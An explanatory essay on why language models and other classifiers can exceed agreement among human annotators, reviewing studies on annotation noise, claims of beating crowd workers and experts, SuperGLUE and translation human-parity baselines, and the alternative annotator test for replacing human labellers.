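Many researchers have believed that a model cannot agree with annotators more than annotators agree with each other. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, for example, was that agreement between annotators is roughly an upper limit on a classifier's performance. Anyone who believes this will find a model that exceeds human agreement either suspicious or astonishing.

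In the noise model, a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other, even if it makes mistakes. A perfect model has f = 0, so its kappa with an annotator is 1 − h, the square root of the annotators' own kappa. For the careless group, the annotators' kappa is 0.25 and the perfect model's is 0.5. The model that is right 77.5 percent of the time falls between them, at 0.35. When two noisy annotators disagree, usually at least one of them has made a mistake, and a more accurate model will agree with the other one.

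Boguslav and Cohen (2017) looked for evidence that inter-annotator agreement limits system performance and found none, even with the help of a professional literature search service. They did find six papers reporting a total of 20 systems that had exceeded agreement, on tasks ranging from picking out medical terms in clinical notes to detecting deception. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) still found the belief in later papers, university lectures and a well-known textbook's slides. They therefore ran simulations to show how a model exceeds the supposed limit.

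In the first simulation, two annotators answered a yes/no question about each item, and the probability of a yes depended on a single number attached to the item. A simple statistical model learned from 1,000 items, half labelled by each annotator, and then labelled 100 new items that both annotators also labelled. Over 100 repetitions, the annotators' kappa with each other averaged about 0.16, and the model's kappa with them averaged about 0.35.

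The model gained by being consistent. Suppose two annotators each independently have a 60 percent chance of answering yes to an item. They will match each other 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent of the time, whereas a model that has the same information and always answers yes will match each of them 60 percent of the time.

The second set of simulations was less favorable to the model. Richie and colleagues gave the two annotators different thresholds for saying yes, varied how erratic they were, added noise to the model's answers in half the cases, and sometimes let the annotators use information that the model didn't have. The model still exceeded the annotators' agreement with each other in 46 of 54 combinations. Different thresholds helped it, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than they were to each other. In all eight combinations where it fell short,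 it lacked information that the annotators were using, and in seven of them its answers were also noisy. It exceeded the annotators' agreement even in one combination where their kappa was 0.61, so the effect does not require very unreliable annotators.

Richie and colleagues also offer reasons why people kept believing that annotator agreement limits model performance. For decades most models were too crude to reach human agreement, and in their simulations models did better when annotators agreed more. Agreement is a reasonable guide to difficulty. *SemClinBr*, a paper on a collection of annotated Portuguese clinical notes, quotes an earlier team's view that agreement is not an upper bound but "an indication of how hard a recognition task is". The belief is also convenient, because a model that has reached the supposed maximum seems to need no further work.

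Noise in human ratings limits how well a model can correlate with their average, but this ceiling is higher than the correlation between two similar rounds of ratings. For numerical ratings, *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) defines the ceiling as the correlation a perfect predictor would have with the average human rating, and shows that it is about the square root of the correlation between the two rounds. Nobody had published suitable data with two full rounds, so Cumlin split the raters of four datasets into halves. In one collection of speech recordings, the halves correlated at about 0.80, which puts the ceiling for either half near 0.89.

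Knowing the ceiling helps to distinguish a poor model from noisy ratings. On another speech dataset, a quality-prediction model's overall correlation with the raters was 0.87, against a ceiling of 0.95. On recordings with sudden bursts of distortion, the correlation was only 0.39 and the ceiling was 0.70, so noisy ratings account for part of the drop and the model for the rest.

The highest correlation a model can reach with human ratings rises as more ratings are averaged. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) estimates that a model predicting how safe people find the places in a set of images could reach a correlation of at most 0.37 with a single rating per image, 0.78 with the average of ten and 0.87 with the average of twenty. A correlation of 0.35 is therefore close to the maximum when the model is compared with single ratings, but far below it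 when the model is compared with averages of twenty.

An individual annotator usually scores well below the highest achievable score. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), one trained rater's fluency scores for language learners correlated at 0.62 with the consensus of 80 raters, while the theoretical maximum was 0.99. A system at 0.65 would outperform the typical rater but remain far below the maximum, so treating 0.62 as the ceiling would lead developers to stop improving the system far too early.

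### How disputed items flatter a model

Most datasets mix easy items with items people disagree on, and an average over both can hide where a model fails. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) grouped items by how much the human labels agreed and compared people with language models in each group. One dataset was MNLI, in which five people had labelled each of about 10,000 sentence pairs by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For the model's label, they took the most frequent of 20 labels that Claude 3 Sonnet gave each pair.

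| Items | Share of items | Alpha among annotators | Alpha between human majority and model majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five annotators agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Less agreement than that | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Over the whole dataset, the model seems to do slightly better than people, but its lead comes entirely from items on which the annotators disagreed. Where all five annotators agreed, the model fell well short of them. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that noisy labels create an illusion that the model approximates the human majority.

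Some of this pattern results from how the comparison is made. Selecting the unanimous items sets the human figure to 1.00, so no model could score higher, and selecting the disputed ones pushes the human figure towards zero. The first column of alphas also compares individuals while the second compares majorities, which gives the model the same advantage it had against the vote of five careless annotators. Elangovan and colleagues also report percent agreement for the same data, and there the model trails people, 82 percent to 88. That measure favors people more because it counts how often one person's label matches a majority that includes that person's own vote.

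The unanimous items are still the best evidence in the study. The model's label differed from the annotators' on 11 percent of them. If errors are independent, even five of the careless annotators above would be right about 99.9 percent of the time when they all gave the same label. So most of these disagreements are probably the model's mistakes, unless the annotators shared a misunderstanding.

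The same thing happened with the experts' coherence ratings in SummEval for Mistral Large 2. The model's alpha with the experts' median rating was 0.55 on the summaries they disagreed about most and only 0.35 on those where all three agreed. It did worse where the experts agreed because people tend to agree most about very good and very bad items, and the model almost never gave a 5, although the experts' median was 5 for more than 24 percent of the summaries.

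Elangovan and colleagues also simulated an annotator who labels at random, to show how misleading results on disputed items can be. Suppose Ana and Ben disagree on every one of 50 yes/no reviews. Each coin flip matches one of them, so the coin agrees with each on about half the reviews. Because Ana and Ben never agree with each other, the coin appears to outperform both. Over a whole dataset, a coin's kappa is about zero, and it can appear better only if the annotators agree less often than chance. That rarely happens across a full project, but it is easy to produce by selecting the hard cases or building a test set from them.

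Having the model label each item 20 times did little to expose its mistakes. The alpha among those labels was 0.96, even though the researchers had set the model to give varied answers. Human mistakes differ from person to person and show up as disagreement, but a model that makes the same mistake all 20 times looks perfectly reliable by this measure.

### Majority votes in fourteen political science studies

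Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested current models on a larger range of tasks. They took one yes/no labelling task, such as deciding whether a text is about taxes or uses moral language, from each of 14 published political science studies, and drew 100 texts per study. Thirteen language models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, labelled the texts, as did the three researchers, who are PhD students in political science. The models and the researchers followed the same written instructions, and the researchers did not discuss the texts with one another.

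Agreement among the three annotators ranged from an alpha of 0.87 for negative campaigning to slightly below zero for emotive rhetoric. In the seven studies where they agreed more, their alpha averaged 0.61. Twelve models, all except the oldest, Mistral 7B, had average alphas with the annotators of between 0.47 and 0.64, so some were above the human average and others below it. In the other seven studies, the human average was 0.28 and the same 12 models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. All 12 were therefore above the human average in these studies, even though their own scores were lower than in the first seven.

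The noise model predicts this result. Applying the square-root correction to these averages puts the models' 1 − f at roughly 0.60 to 0.82 in the first group of studies and 0.55 to 0.83 in the second. By this estimate, the models were about as good in both groups, and they won every comparison in the second because human agreement was lower. The estimate is rough because it uses averages over very different tasks and assumes independent errors.

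The disagreements clustered on particular texts. Nakamura and colleagues set aside one person at a time and checked whether the other two agreed about a text. In the first group of studies, models matched the person set aside on about 89 percent of the texts where the other two agreed, and on 66 percent of those where they didn't. The models also disagreed with one another much more on texts that divided the people. For two of the studies, the researchers recruited specialists, who agreed with one another 93 percent of the time on texts where the models agreed and 60 percent of the time on texts where the models were split.

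Nakamura and colleagues take this as evidence that ambiguous texts and instructions cause much of the disagreement, and they see little reason to prefer attentive human coders for quality alone. The specialists' results support the claim about ambiguity, since expertise did not remove the difficulty. The design does not fully support the claim about human coders, because the three people had no training, practice round or discussion. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more, and they present the result as a comparison under shared instructions, not as a comparison of models with trained experts.

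They also measured the effect of voting. They kept the texts, instructions and model labels the same, but replaced the individual human labels with the label that at least two of the three people had chosen. The models' alpha with the human labels rose by 0.08 on average. Comparing a vote among the models with individual people's labels raised alpha by 0.07. A model will therefore look better in a study that reports agreement with a majority vote than in one that reports agreement with individuals, even if everyone gave the same labels in both.

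At these levels of agreement, the noise model would predict a gain of somewhat more than 0.1 from the human vote. A smaller gain makes sense if the disagreements are mostly on a few hard texts, where a third opinion does little to settle the label.

Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one of the 14 tasks, which asked whether documents from foreign-policy crises discuss an adversary's domestic politics. The new instructions had clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. When the same three people labelled the same texts again, their alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models improved too, and several reached between 0.54 and 0.64. A model with an alpha of 0.4 would have comfortably beaten the human coders under the first instructions, but even the best models only came close to them under the second.

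## Published claims of beating annotators and who the annotators were

Researchers who use language models as annotators still cite two studies from spring 2023. One reported that ChatGPT labels texts better than crowd workers, and the other found that it outperforms both crowd workers and experts. The claim about crowd workers holds up fairly well, but whether ChatGPT outperforms experts depends on who counts as an expert.

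### ChatGPT and the crowd workers

*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) used 6,183 tweets and newspaper articles, mostly about content moderation, the screening of social media posts. Depending on the text, annotators judged whether it was relevant, which of six topics it covered, whether it supported repealing Section 230 (an American internet law), whether it presented moderation as a problem or a solution, and which of fourteen policy frames it used.

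Political science students trained by the researchers produced the reference labels. Two students labelled each text independently, and accuracy was measured only on texts where they agreed. Two crowd workers from Mechanical Turk also labelled each text. All the crowd workers were in the United States and had the "Master" status that Amazon gives to selected workers, and employers had approved more than 90 percent of their earlier work. The crowd workers and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) got the same written instructions as the students, but the researchers describe training only for the students.

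On average, ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers, at about a thirtieth of the price. It was more accurate on most tasks, but not all. Two crowd workers gave the same label 56 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for two students. On a yes/no question with evenly balanced answers, 56 percent agreement would give a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.12. Some tasks had many more labels, which makes chance agreement less likely, but the crowd workers evidently found the work much harder than the students did.

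The task was difficult partly because some of its rules were ones an outsider would not guess. A tweet by Donald Trump that Twitter had labelled "disputed" counted as irrelevant to content moderation, because the tweet was an example of moderation and did not discuss it. Gilardi and colleagues say the test was hard for ChatGPT because they had developed most of the categories for their own research, but this also made it hard for the crowd workers. ChatGPT's lead also tended to be larger on tasks where the students agreed less. This may mean that ChatGPT does especially well on complex tasks, but the same pattern would appear if crowd workers most need the students' training on those tasks.

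None of this refutes the claim in the title. People do hire Mechanical Turk workers and give them written instructions, and Gilardi and colleagues tried to select good ones. But a reader would be wrong to take "crowd workers" to mean people in general, or even crowd workers with proper training.

The abstract also claims that ChatGPT had higher intercoder agreement than the students on every task. The students' figure measures agreement between two people, while ChatGPT's measures agreement between two runs of the same model. Those runs matched 91 percent of the time at the default setting and 97 percent when the researchers made the output less random. High agreement doesn't show accuracy, since a program that labelled every tweet "relevant" would agree with itself 100 percent of the time. The study compares ChatGPT with trained annotators only on agreement, because the students' labels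 were the answer key, so it can't show whether ChatGPT was more accurate than they were. On tweets from January 2023, ChatGPT matched the students' yes/no labels for relevance only 59 percent of the time, which Gilardi and colleagues attribute to a lack of examples in the prompt.

### GPT-4 and the experts

Party membership is a rare label that can be checked against something other than human opinion. *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages* (Törnberg, 2023) tested GPT-4 and people on 500 tweets that US senators had posted in the two months before the 2020 election, half from each party. GPT-4 and the people got the same instructions and guessed whether each tweet's author was a Democrat or a Republican.

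Ten Mechanical Turk workers labelled each tweet. They too were Masters living in the United States. Each batch of 50 questions came with four control questions with obvious answers, such as a tweet whose author says he is a Democrat. Törnberg rejected the work of anyone who missed a control question or whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

Törnberg added these checks because the crowd in an earlier pilot, without strict quality control, had done no better than chance. Comparing GPT-4 with that crowd would have made its advantage look larger, but he built a stronger baseline and mentioned the failed pilot in the paper. The resulting crowd was probably better than most annotation projects can get, since a project without an answer key cannot reject people for low accuracy.

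GPT-4 was more accurate than every individual annotator and than the most common answer of the ten crowd workers. The experts, two political science researchers, were more accurate than most individual crowd workers but less accurate than the crowd's most common answer.

The word "experts" is the disputable part of the claim. Törnberg writes that the two experts had a strong general understanding of politics but did not work specifically on the United States. Yet he also says that some of the tweets required detailed knowledge, such as where the two parties stood on particular issues in Oklahoma. Most readers of the title would probably picture specialists in American parties, and the study tested none. GPT-4 might well have beaten such specialists too, since ten screened Americans voting together are a respectable opponent, and some tweets, such as a senator's lament for a dead friend, would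 have stumped any specialist.

GPT-4 may also have been trained on some of the tweets, along with their authors' names, since the tweets were more than two years old. Gilardi and colleagues had the same worry about their older tweets, so they added the 2023 sample.

The early replies were mostly about reliability. Törnberg cites Reiss (2023), who suggested that ChatGPT's varying answers limit its usefulness for annotation, and objects that Reiss did not check whether people are any more consistent. He then shows that GPT-4's alpha across repeated runs was much higher than the alphas among the crowd workers and among the experts. Like the comparison between ChatGPT and the students, this one is flawed because it compares one model's agreement with itself to agreement between different people. Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues (2023) titled their follow-up *Are Chatbots Reliable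 Text Annotators? Sometimes*.

*A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) summarizes Törnberg's result as GPT-4 outperforming "human annotators" on political tweets, but leaves out who the annotators were. The survey also describes a comparison by He and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 beat crowd workers on one of three yes/no tasks and matched them on the other two.

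### How SuperGLUE got its human scores

Claims of superhuman language understanding predate ChatGPT, and many rested on SuperGLUE. The table shows what Declerck and colleagues found about the people whose answers produced SuperGLUE's human scores. The last column gives the best score among the five leading systems at the time.

| Task | Who the people were | Items they answered | Human score | Best system |
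|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word in Context | Annotators without lexicographic training or dictionary definitions | 300 of 1,400 | 80.0 | 77.7 |
| MultiRC (reading) | Four native speakers, pay unknown | All 166 | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | Paid annotators, five per item, after 20 practice examples | 500 of 3,000 | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| ReCoRD (reading) | 2,257 crowd workers | All 10,000 | 91.7 | 96.4 |
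| Six other tasks | Crowd workers, five per item, after 30 practice examples | Mostly 100 per task | 76.6 to 100 | 72.9 to 100 |

The systems won on six of the ten tasks. Not every design choice lowered the human scores. For the six tasks in the last row, SuperGLUE admitted only workers who had scored at or above the median during practice, and the systems led on only three of those tasks.

Declerck and colleagues object more to the conditions of the comparison, which they consider unfair, than to the choice of people. The leading systems had trained on the datasets and could learn quirks of labelling that a person with 30 practice examples would hardly notice. In an example from CommitmentBank, one of the six tasks, a speaker says "I don't think they should abolish it", and the official answer to whether "they should abolish it" follows is "false". Strictly speaking, one person's doubt doesn't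 settle whether something should be abolished. But in this dataset the answer is usually "false" when the phrase is negated and "true" when it appears word for word, a pattern a system can learn without following the conversation.

ChatGPT, prompted without examples from the tasks, scored below the human baseline on all five SuperGLUE tasks for which Declerck and colleagues quote results. On CommitmentBank it scored 89.3, compared with 95.8 for people. On COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, it scored 58, compared with 100 for people. This fits the suspicion that dataset-specific training raised scores considerably, although ChatGPT may just have been worse at the tasks.

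The answer key was sometimes wrong as well. One MultiRC question about what affects a change in an object's motion lists "Mass of the object" and "The object's mass" as separate answers. The key marks one true and the other false, so even someone who understands the question perfectly must lose a point.

Declerck and colleagues asked 25 people at a language-technology conference in Copenhagen to judge six Word in Context items. The majority disagreed with the official label on three. One of these labels marks "fall" as having the same meaning in "fall asleep" and "she fell to pieces", and 17 of the 24 people who answered disagreed. Six items are far too few to estimate an error rate, and the researchers may have chosen them for being debatable. But the results do show that when humans score 80 on this task, a fair amount of their disagreement with the labels can be reasonable.

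Bad test items can hide a human lead over systems. *Human vs. Muppet* looked separately at items from GLUE, the older benchmark, on which all five annotators agreed, and found that the gap between people and systems was more than 3 points wider. Some of that increase comes from selecting items that people find easy, but on some tasks the systems also scored lower on these items than on the full test. Clear items should not be harder for a system that understands the task, so Declerck and colleagues suspect that the systems had learned quirks of the data.

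### Human parity in translation

In machine translation, translators produce the human baseline, and raters judge whether it is better than the machine's version. A careless rater can therefore distort the comparison as much as a bad translator can.

In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018), Hassan, Aue and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system had reached human parity, which they defined as no statistically significant difference between raters' scores for the machine's translations and for human ones. The raters were bilingual crowd workers, who saw one Chinese sentence at a time with one English version and moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. The researchers mixed in deliberately spoiled translations to catch unreliable raters.

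Hassan and colleagues compared their translation system with two human baselines. They claimed parity with professional translations, and reported separately that the system was significantly better than "crowd-sourced non-professional translations". They also pointed out that parity does not mean outperforming people. The crowd-sourced translations would be a weak baseline for almost any claim about human translators, because Hassan and colleagues had found that crowd workers often use online machine translation themselves and that many seem to have only a rudimentary grasp of one of the languages.

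The definition was weak because it counts an undetected difference as parity, and noise in the ratings makes real differences harder to detect. If raters had moved the slider at random, almost any system would have counted as equal to a professional. The spoiled translations guard against random answers, but not against honest raters who can't see the difference from the material they are given.

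Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, suspected that this had happened. They took professional and machine translations from the data that Microsoft had released and showed them to professional translators with an average of 13.7 years of experience. Four of these raters saw the Chinese text and chose the version that better expressed its meaning. Four others saw only the English and chose the version that was better English. Both groups judged single sentences and whole articles. Leaving out ties, their choices were:

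| Question | Text shown | Preferred the human version | Preferred the machine version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which expresses the meaning better? | Sentence | 86 | 103 |
| Which expresses the meaning better? | Whole article | 104 | 74 |
| Which is better English? | Sentence | 106 | 66 |
| Which is better English? | Whole article | 99 | 44 |

Every difference except the one in the first row is statistically significant. That row is the closest to Microsoft's own test, and the professionals' judgments there, like the crowd workers', showed no significant difference between the two. Using professionals did not by itself overturn the result on meaning, but also showing them the whole article did.

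For example, in an article about an app that helps people get parked cars moved, the professional translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" within six sentences. Someone who sees the sentences separately and out of order is unlikely to notice the inconsistency. The machine translated each sentence on its own, while human translators can use the whole article, so judging sentences in isolation hid an advantage the humans had.

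The answers to the question about English are harder to interpret. Native English speakers preferred the human version even in single sentences, but they were different raters answering a different question. Läubli and colleagues suggest that most raters who saw the Chinese were native Chinese speakers and may have been more tolerant of literal translations.

They also used only articles first written in Chinese. A translation test set may contain articles first written in English, in which case the supposed human translation is the original text and the machine has translated a translation. Toral and colleagues (2018) examined this problem in more detail around the same time, and stressed the importance of using expert translators as raters. This is compatible with Läubli's finding about context, since an expert may need the whole article to use that expertise.

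The reassessment has limits too. Agreement among the professional translators was low, with kappas between 0.13 and 0.32, so the result depends on combining many inconsistent judgments from a few people. Läubli and colleagues had expected the professionals to prefer the human versions and designed the test to make any difference easier to see. They write that a different outcome would not imply an error by either team. The argument went on for years, and *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) examined similar claims from a 2019 translation competition.

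None of these studies or critiques shows or alleges that anyone weakened a human baseline on purpose. Läubli and colleagues praise Microsoft's researchers for releasing their data and for guarding against inconsistent raters. Declerck and colleagues criticize estimates of human performance as naive and vague. Törnberg screened crowd workers for quality, as did Gilardi and colleagues.

### Six people and a trillion words

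More recent studies have compared models with how well people agree with each other, often to justify using models as annotators. Essential AI, a company, built *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a collection of 23.6 billion web documents labelled by subject, page type, difficulty and other properties. Essential AI judged candidate labelling models by their agreement with two strong language models, and ran a small experiment to show that this was a reasonable substitute for agreement with people.

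Six people labelled 1,150 documents for subject, type of page, depth of reasoning and educational level, with three people labelling each half. Averaged over the four properties, kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.54 between two people and from 0.48 to 0.74 between a person and a model (Claude Sonnet 3.5 or DeepSeek-V3). Each of the six agreed more with the models than with the other people. The appendix on the experiment does not describe the annotators' background or training.

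With three people in a group, the noise model gives a separate estimate of each person's reliability, or 1 − h. Call the people in the first group A, B and C. The kappa between any two of them is the product of their reliabilities, so

1 − h_A = √(κ_AB × κ_AC / κ_BC) = √(0.41 × 0.50 / 0.54) ≈ 0.62

The same calculation gives the other five people reliabilities between 0.56 and 0.81. Dividing a model's kappa with a person by that person's reliability then gives an estimate of the model's reliability. Across the six people, these estimates average 0.92 for Claude and 0.97 for DeepSeek, so both models look more reliable than the most reliable person.

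This may be too generous. Three of the twelve estimates behind those averages are above 1, which is impossible. The two models should also have a kappa of about 0.89 with each other, but the actual figure is 0.81. Both problems would appear if the models and the people made some of the same mistakes, which would inflate the models' scores. The models may still have been better than these six people, but it isn't known whether they would have been better than six trained cataloguers. Cataloguers are a relevant comparison because the subject labels come from a scheme modelled on a library's.

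### Students, a senior researcher and three models

*Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, the July 2026 study of evaluative language, is more informative because it includes an expert. Its 24 annotators were linguistics students who labelled transcripts of TED talks, two students per talk. They marked whether each sentence was evaluative and, if so, whether it expressed a feeling (affect), judged someone's behaviour (judgement) or assessed a thing (appreciation). The expert, a senior researcher who knew the theory behind these categories, labelled 440 of the sentences, and those labels served as the reference. The table gives the average alphas.

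| Who agrees with whom | Evaluative or not | Affect | Judgement | Appreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two students | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| The two students and the senior researcher | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Qwen and the senior researcher | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Llama and the senior researcher | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Mistral and the senior researcher | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

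The study claims that the models agreed with the senior researcher more than the students did on the three categories. The second row measures agreement among all three people, so it includes the students' disagreements with each other and isn't quite the right comparison. A three-way alpha is roughly the average of its three pairwise alphas, so the students' own agreement with the senior researcher works out to about 0.26 for affect, 0.15 for judgement and 0.28 for appreciation. The models still lead on all three, though their lead on appreciation shrinks to a few hundredths.

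The models also had help that the students didn't. The researchers tried three prompts on one model and kept the one that scored highest against the senior researcher's labels. The prompts scored 0.24, 0.43 and 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the choice of prompt mattered a lot. The students were trained, but they had no chance to compare their finished labels and settle disagreements.

Agreement among the students did not reliably indicate whether they were right. On talks about entertainment, they agreed with each other unusually well about which sentences were evaluative, but when the senior researcher was included, agreement was among the lowest of the eleven subjects. With only one expert, there is no way to tell whether the students shared a misunderstanding or the senior researcher's judgments were unusual.

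The researchers conclude that the models' labels, like the students', were too unreliable for training data. This seems right, since the best figure in the table is 0.47. Their remark that a model can attain "a level of performance comparable to that of a senior researcher" is harder to accept, because the senior researcher's labels were the answer key and no second expert labelled the sentences to show what a comparable level would be.

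### A hate-speech study in which the models did badly

Not every recent comparison favours the models. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 models, most of them from 2024, on 5,000 Bangla social-media comments that people had given labels such as "harassment", "violence" and "not hateful". Several models did poorly. GPT-4o Mini's kappa with the human labels was about 0.42 on one group of comments about politicians.

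Noisy labels can mislead in this direction too. Hasan and colleagues say people struggle to agree on the task, which limits how high any model's kappa can go. A kappa of 0.42 would be poor if two careful annotators reached 0.8, but respectable if they reached 0.4.

Their stronger evidence doesn't depend on a human baseline. They told a model that it was a female annotator, then a male one, and checked whether its label for the same comment changed. They also varied the wording of the instructions. They report substantial instability, which is a fault in the model no matter who wrote the reference labels.

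### A claim that stopped short

In November 2026, Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues had figures in *Auto-Features* that many researchers would have reported as the model beating the annotators. They worked with the car-sales site Autotrader UK to match phrases in adverts to features in the manufacturer's catalogue for the exact car advertised. An annotator saw a phrase and about 16 possible features, and picked those that fitted.

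The annotators were university students, mostly on master's courses in science and engineering, who earned credit towards coursework. They didn't need to know anything about cars, but they had a briefing and a practice round before each stage and could search the web. The model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, received the same lists.

Two students had a kappa of 0.641 with each other, and the model had a kappa of 0.682 with a student. The gap was wider on a version of alpha that suits questions with several correct answers, at 0.556 against 0.679, and the 95 percent confidence intervals did not overlap. Ventirozos and colleagues acknowledge that the model appears better, but they claim only that it is as reliable as one more human annotator, because the students' figure came from the 108 tasks that two students had both done, while the model's came from 1,301. If the 108 tasks happened to be harder, people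 would look less consistent than they are.

The restraint was also justified because they had developed the model's prompt on the same 1,301 tasks, so its agreement on them is probably somewhat higher than it would be on new ones. Scoring the model on just the 108 shared tasks would have removed the difference in samples, but the result would have been imprecise. The confidence interval for the students' kappa already runs from 0.549 to 0.725.

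Pairs of students gave exactly the same answer only 52.5 percent of the time, but most of their disagreement was less serious than that figure suggests. A catalogue may list the same feature under two names, and one student would tick both where another ticked one. The two students chose entirely different features, or one chose some and the other chose none, in just 22 percent of cases.

Ventirozos and colleagues also used the model to check the students. Their preregistered rule was to flag anyone who agreed poorly with both the model and other students, but it flagged nobody because too few tasks had two human answers. They then removed two annotators on the model's evidence alone, after reading every affected record and finding that both had misunderstood the task. One had matched the word "Alarm" to a power socket and a leather steering wheel. The model's labels replaced theirs on 30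 records, and the model's kappa with the human labels over all 5,440 records rose from 0.687 to 0.693.

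## Statistical tests for replacing annotators, and how weak annotators affect them

Ventirozos and colleagues claimed only that their model was as reliable as one more annotator. Replacement tests turn claims of that kind into a yes-or-no decision. These tests compare the model only with the people who labelled the data, so weak annotators can shift the result for or against the model.

### The alternative annotator test, step by step

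Calderon and colleagues call their procedure the alternative annotator test, or alt-test. They recommend at least three annotators, because two can't form a consensus. They found that 50 to 100 items are usually enough.

A researcher again leaves out one annotator at a time. Suppose she starts with Chloe. On 14 of the 100 restaurant reviews, the model matches more of the remaining annotators' labels than Chloe does. Chloe matches more on 8, and they tie on 78. A tie counts for both, so the model does at least as well as Chloe on 92 reviews, and Chloe does at least as well as the model on 86. The two advantage probabilities are therefore 0.92 and 0.86.

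To allow for luck, she gives each review a score of 1 if Chloe did better, −1 if the model did, and 0 for a tie. The average score, d̄, is (8 − 14)/100 = −0.06, which is also the difference between the two advantage probabilities. The test statistic is

t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

where ε is the margin, s is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of reviews. The more negative t is, the stronger the evidence that the model falls short of Chloe by less than the margin, if it falls short at all. Here s is about 0.47. With a margin of 0.1, t is about −3.4 and the model wins against Chloe. With no margin, t is about −1.3, and a lead of that size could easily be luck. The same reviews therefore support replacing Chloe, but not the claim that the model is better than she is.

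Testing against Ana, Ben and Chloe separately gives the model three chances of a lucky win. Calderon and colleagues correct for this with the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which keeps the expected share of wins that are false to at most 5 percent. With three annotators, the researcher compares the smallest p-value with 0.009, the middle one with 0.018 and the largest with 0.027. She finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, then counts that one and any smaller ones as wins. If the model does equally well against all three people on 100 items, it needs a t of about −1.95 or lower against each.

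The winning rate is the share of annotators that the model beats in this way. A model passes if its winning rate is at least 0.5, so with three annotators it must beat at least two.

### What the margin allows

Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. The margin is largest for experts because replacing them saves the most money and effort. They write that other values can be valid if the researcher gives good reasons.

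Across four models and ten datasets, almost every model passed on almost every dataset when the margin was above 0.3, and almost none passed on any dataset when it was below 0.05. Between those values, the result can depend on how much the researcher thinks human labour is worth.

The margin for experts is generous. If a researcher compares the model from the noise examples, which is 77.5 percent accurate, with three of the careful annotators, who are 92.5 percent accurate, the reviews on which each annotator does better will outnumber those on which the model does better by an average of about 14 in every 100. This shortfall of 0.14 is within the margin of 0.2, so the model should pass once the researcher has about 260 reviews, even though it is 15 points less accurate than the people it replaces.

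### Why noisy annotators can hurt a model or help it

Calderon and colleagues make two statements about poor annotators that seem to conflict. They write that a model is less likely to pass the test when annotators disagree a lot, whether because they are untrained, unsuited to the task or working from unclear guidelines. In the next passage, on misuse, they warn that a model might pass because the annotators are weak and disagree.

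Both statements refer to the same simulations, which use the same noise model as the careful and careless groups, with three annotators and 30 to 200 items. With four categories, noise levels of 0.1 and 0.5 give the annotators kappas of about 0.8 and 0.2. A model with the same noise level as the annotators passes with fewer than 50 items at a margin of 0.2, but not at margins below 0.1. With no margin, a model can pass if its noise level is more than 0.3 below theirs.

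The apparent conflict comes from holding different things fixed. The next table gives the values of t to expect with 100 items, three equally good annotators and four equally common labels.

| Annotators' accuracy | Model's accuracy | d̄ | t with no margin | t with a margin of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92.5% | 77.5% | +0.14 | +2.9 | +0.9 |
| 77.5% | 92.5% | −0.12 | −2.6 | −4.7 |
| 62.5% | 77.5% | −0.09 | −1.6 | −3.3 |

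In the last two rows the model has the same real lead of 15 points, but with the noisier annotators the measured lead shrinks from 0.12 to 0.09, and the model no longer passes without a margin. Disagreement makes passing harder here because the remaining annotators are the standard for each comparison, and when they are often wrong they sometimes credit the wrong side.

A researcher who wanted the model to win would compare the first row with the third. The model is the same in both, but replacing careful annotators with careless ones moves t from +2.9 to −1.6, or from +0.9 to −3.3 with the margin for crowd workers. Worse annotators make the comparison less precise, but this effect is smaller than that of the lower standard they set for the model. The warning about misuse is therefore correct, and the statement about disagreement offers little protection against a researcher who has already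 chosen a model and then picks annotators to suit it.

### Ties

Ties help a model for a different reason. They add nothing to d̄, so many ties pull it towards zero, which passes the test if the margin is positive and there are enough items. Calderon and colleagues found that with unreliable annotators, adding categories makes passing easier. The model and the left-out annotator both tend to pick labels that neither of the other annotators chose, so they tie with scores of zero.

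In an extreme case, three annotators and a model all label at random, choosing among 16 equally common categories. The model and the annotator it is compared with tie on about 79 percent of items. With 100 items and a margin of 0.1, the expected t is about −2.2, so the random model should pass. With four categories there are fewer ties, and the expected t is only about −1.5, which is not enough to pass.

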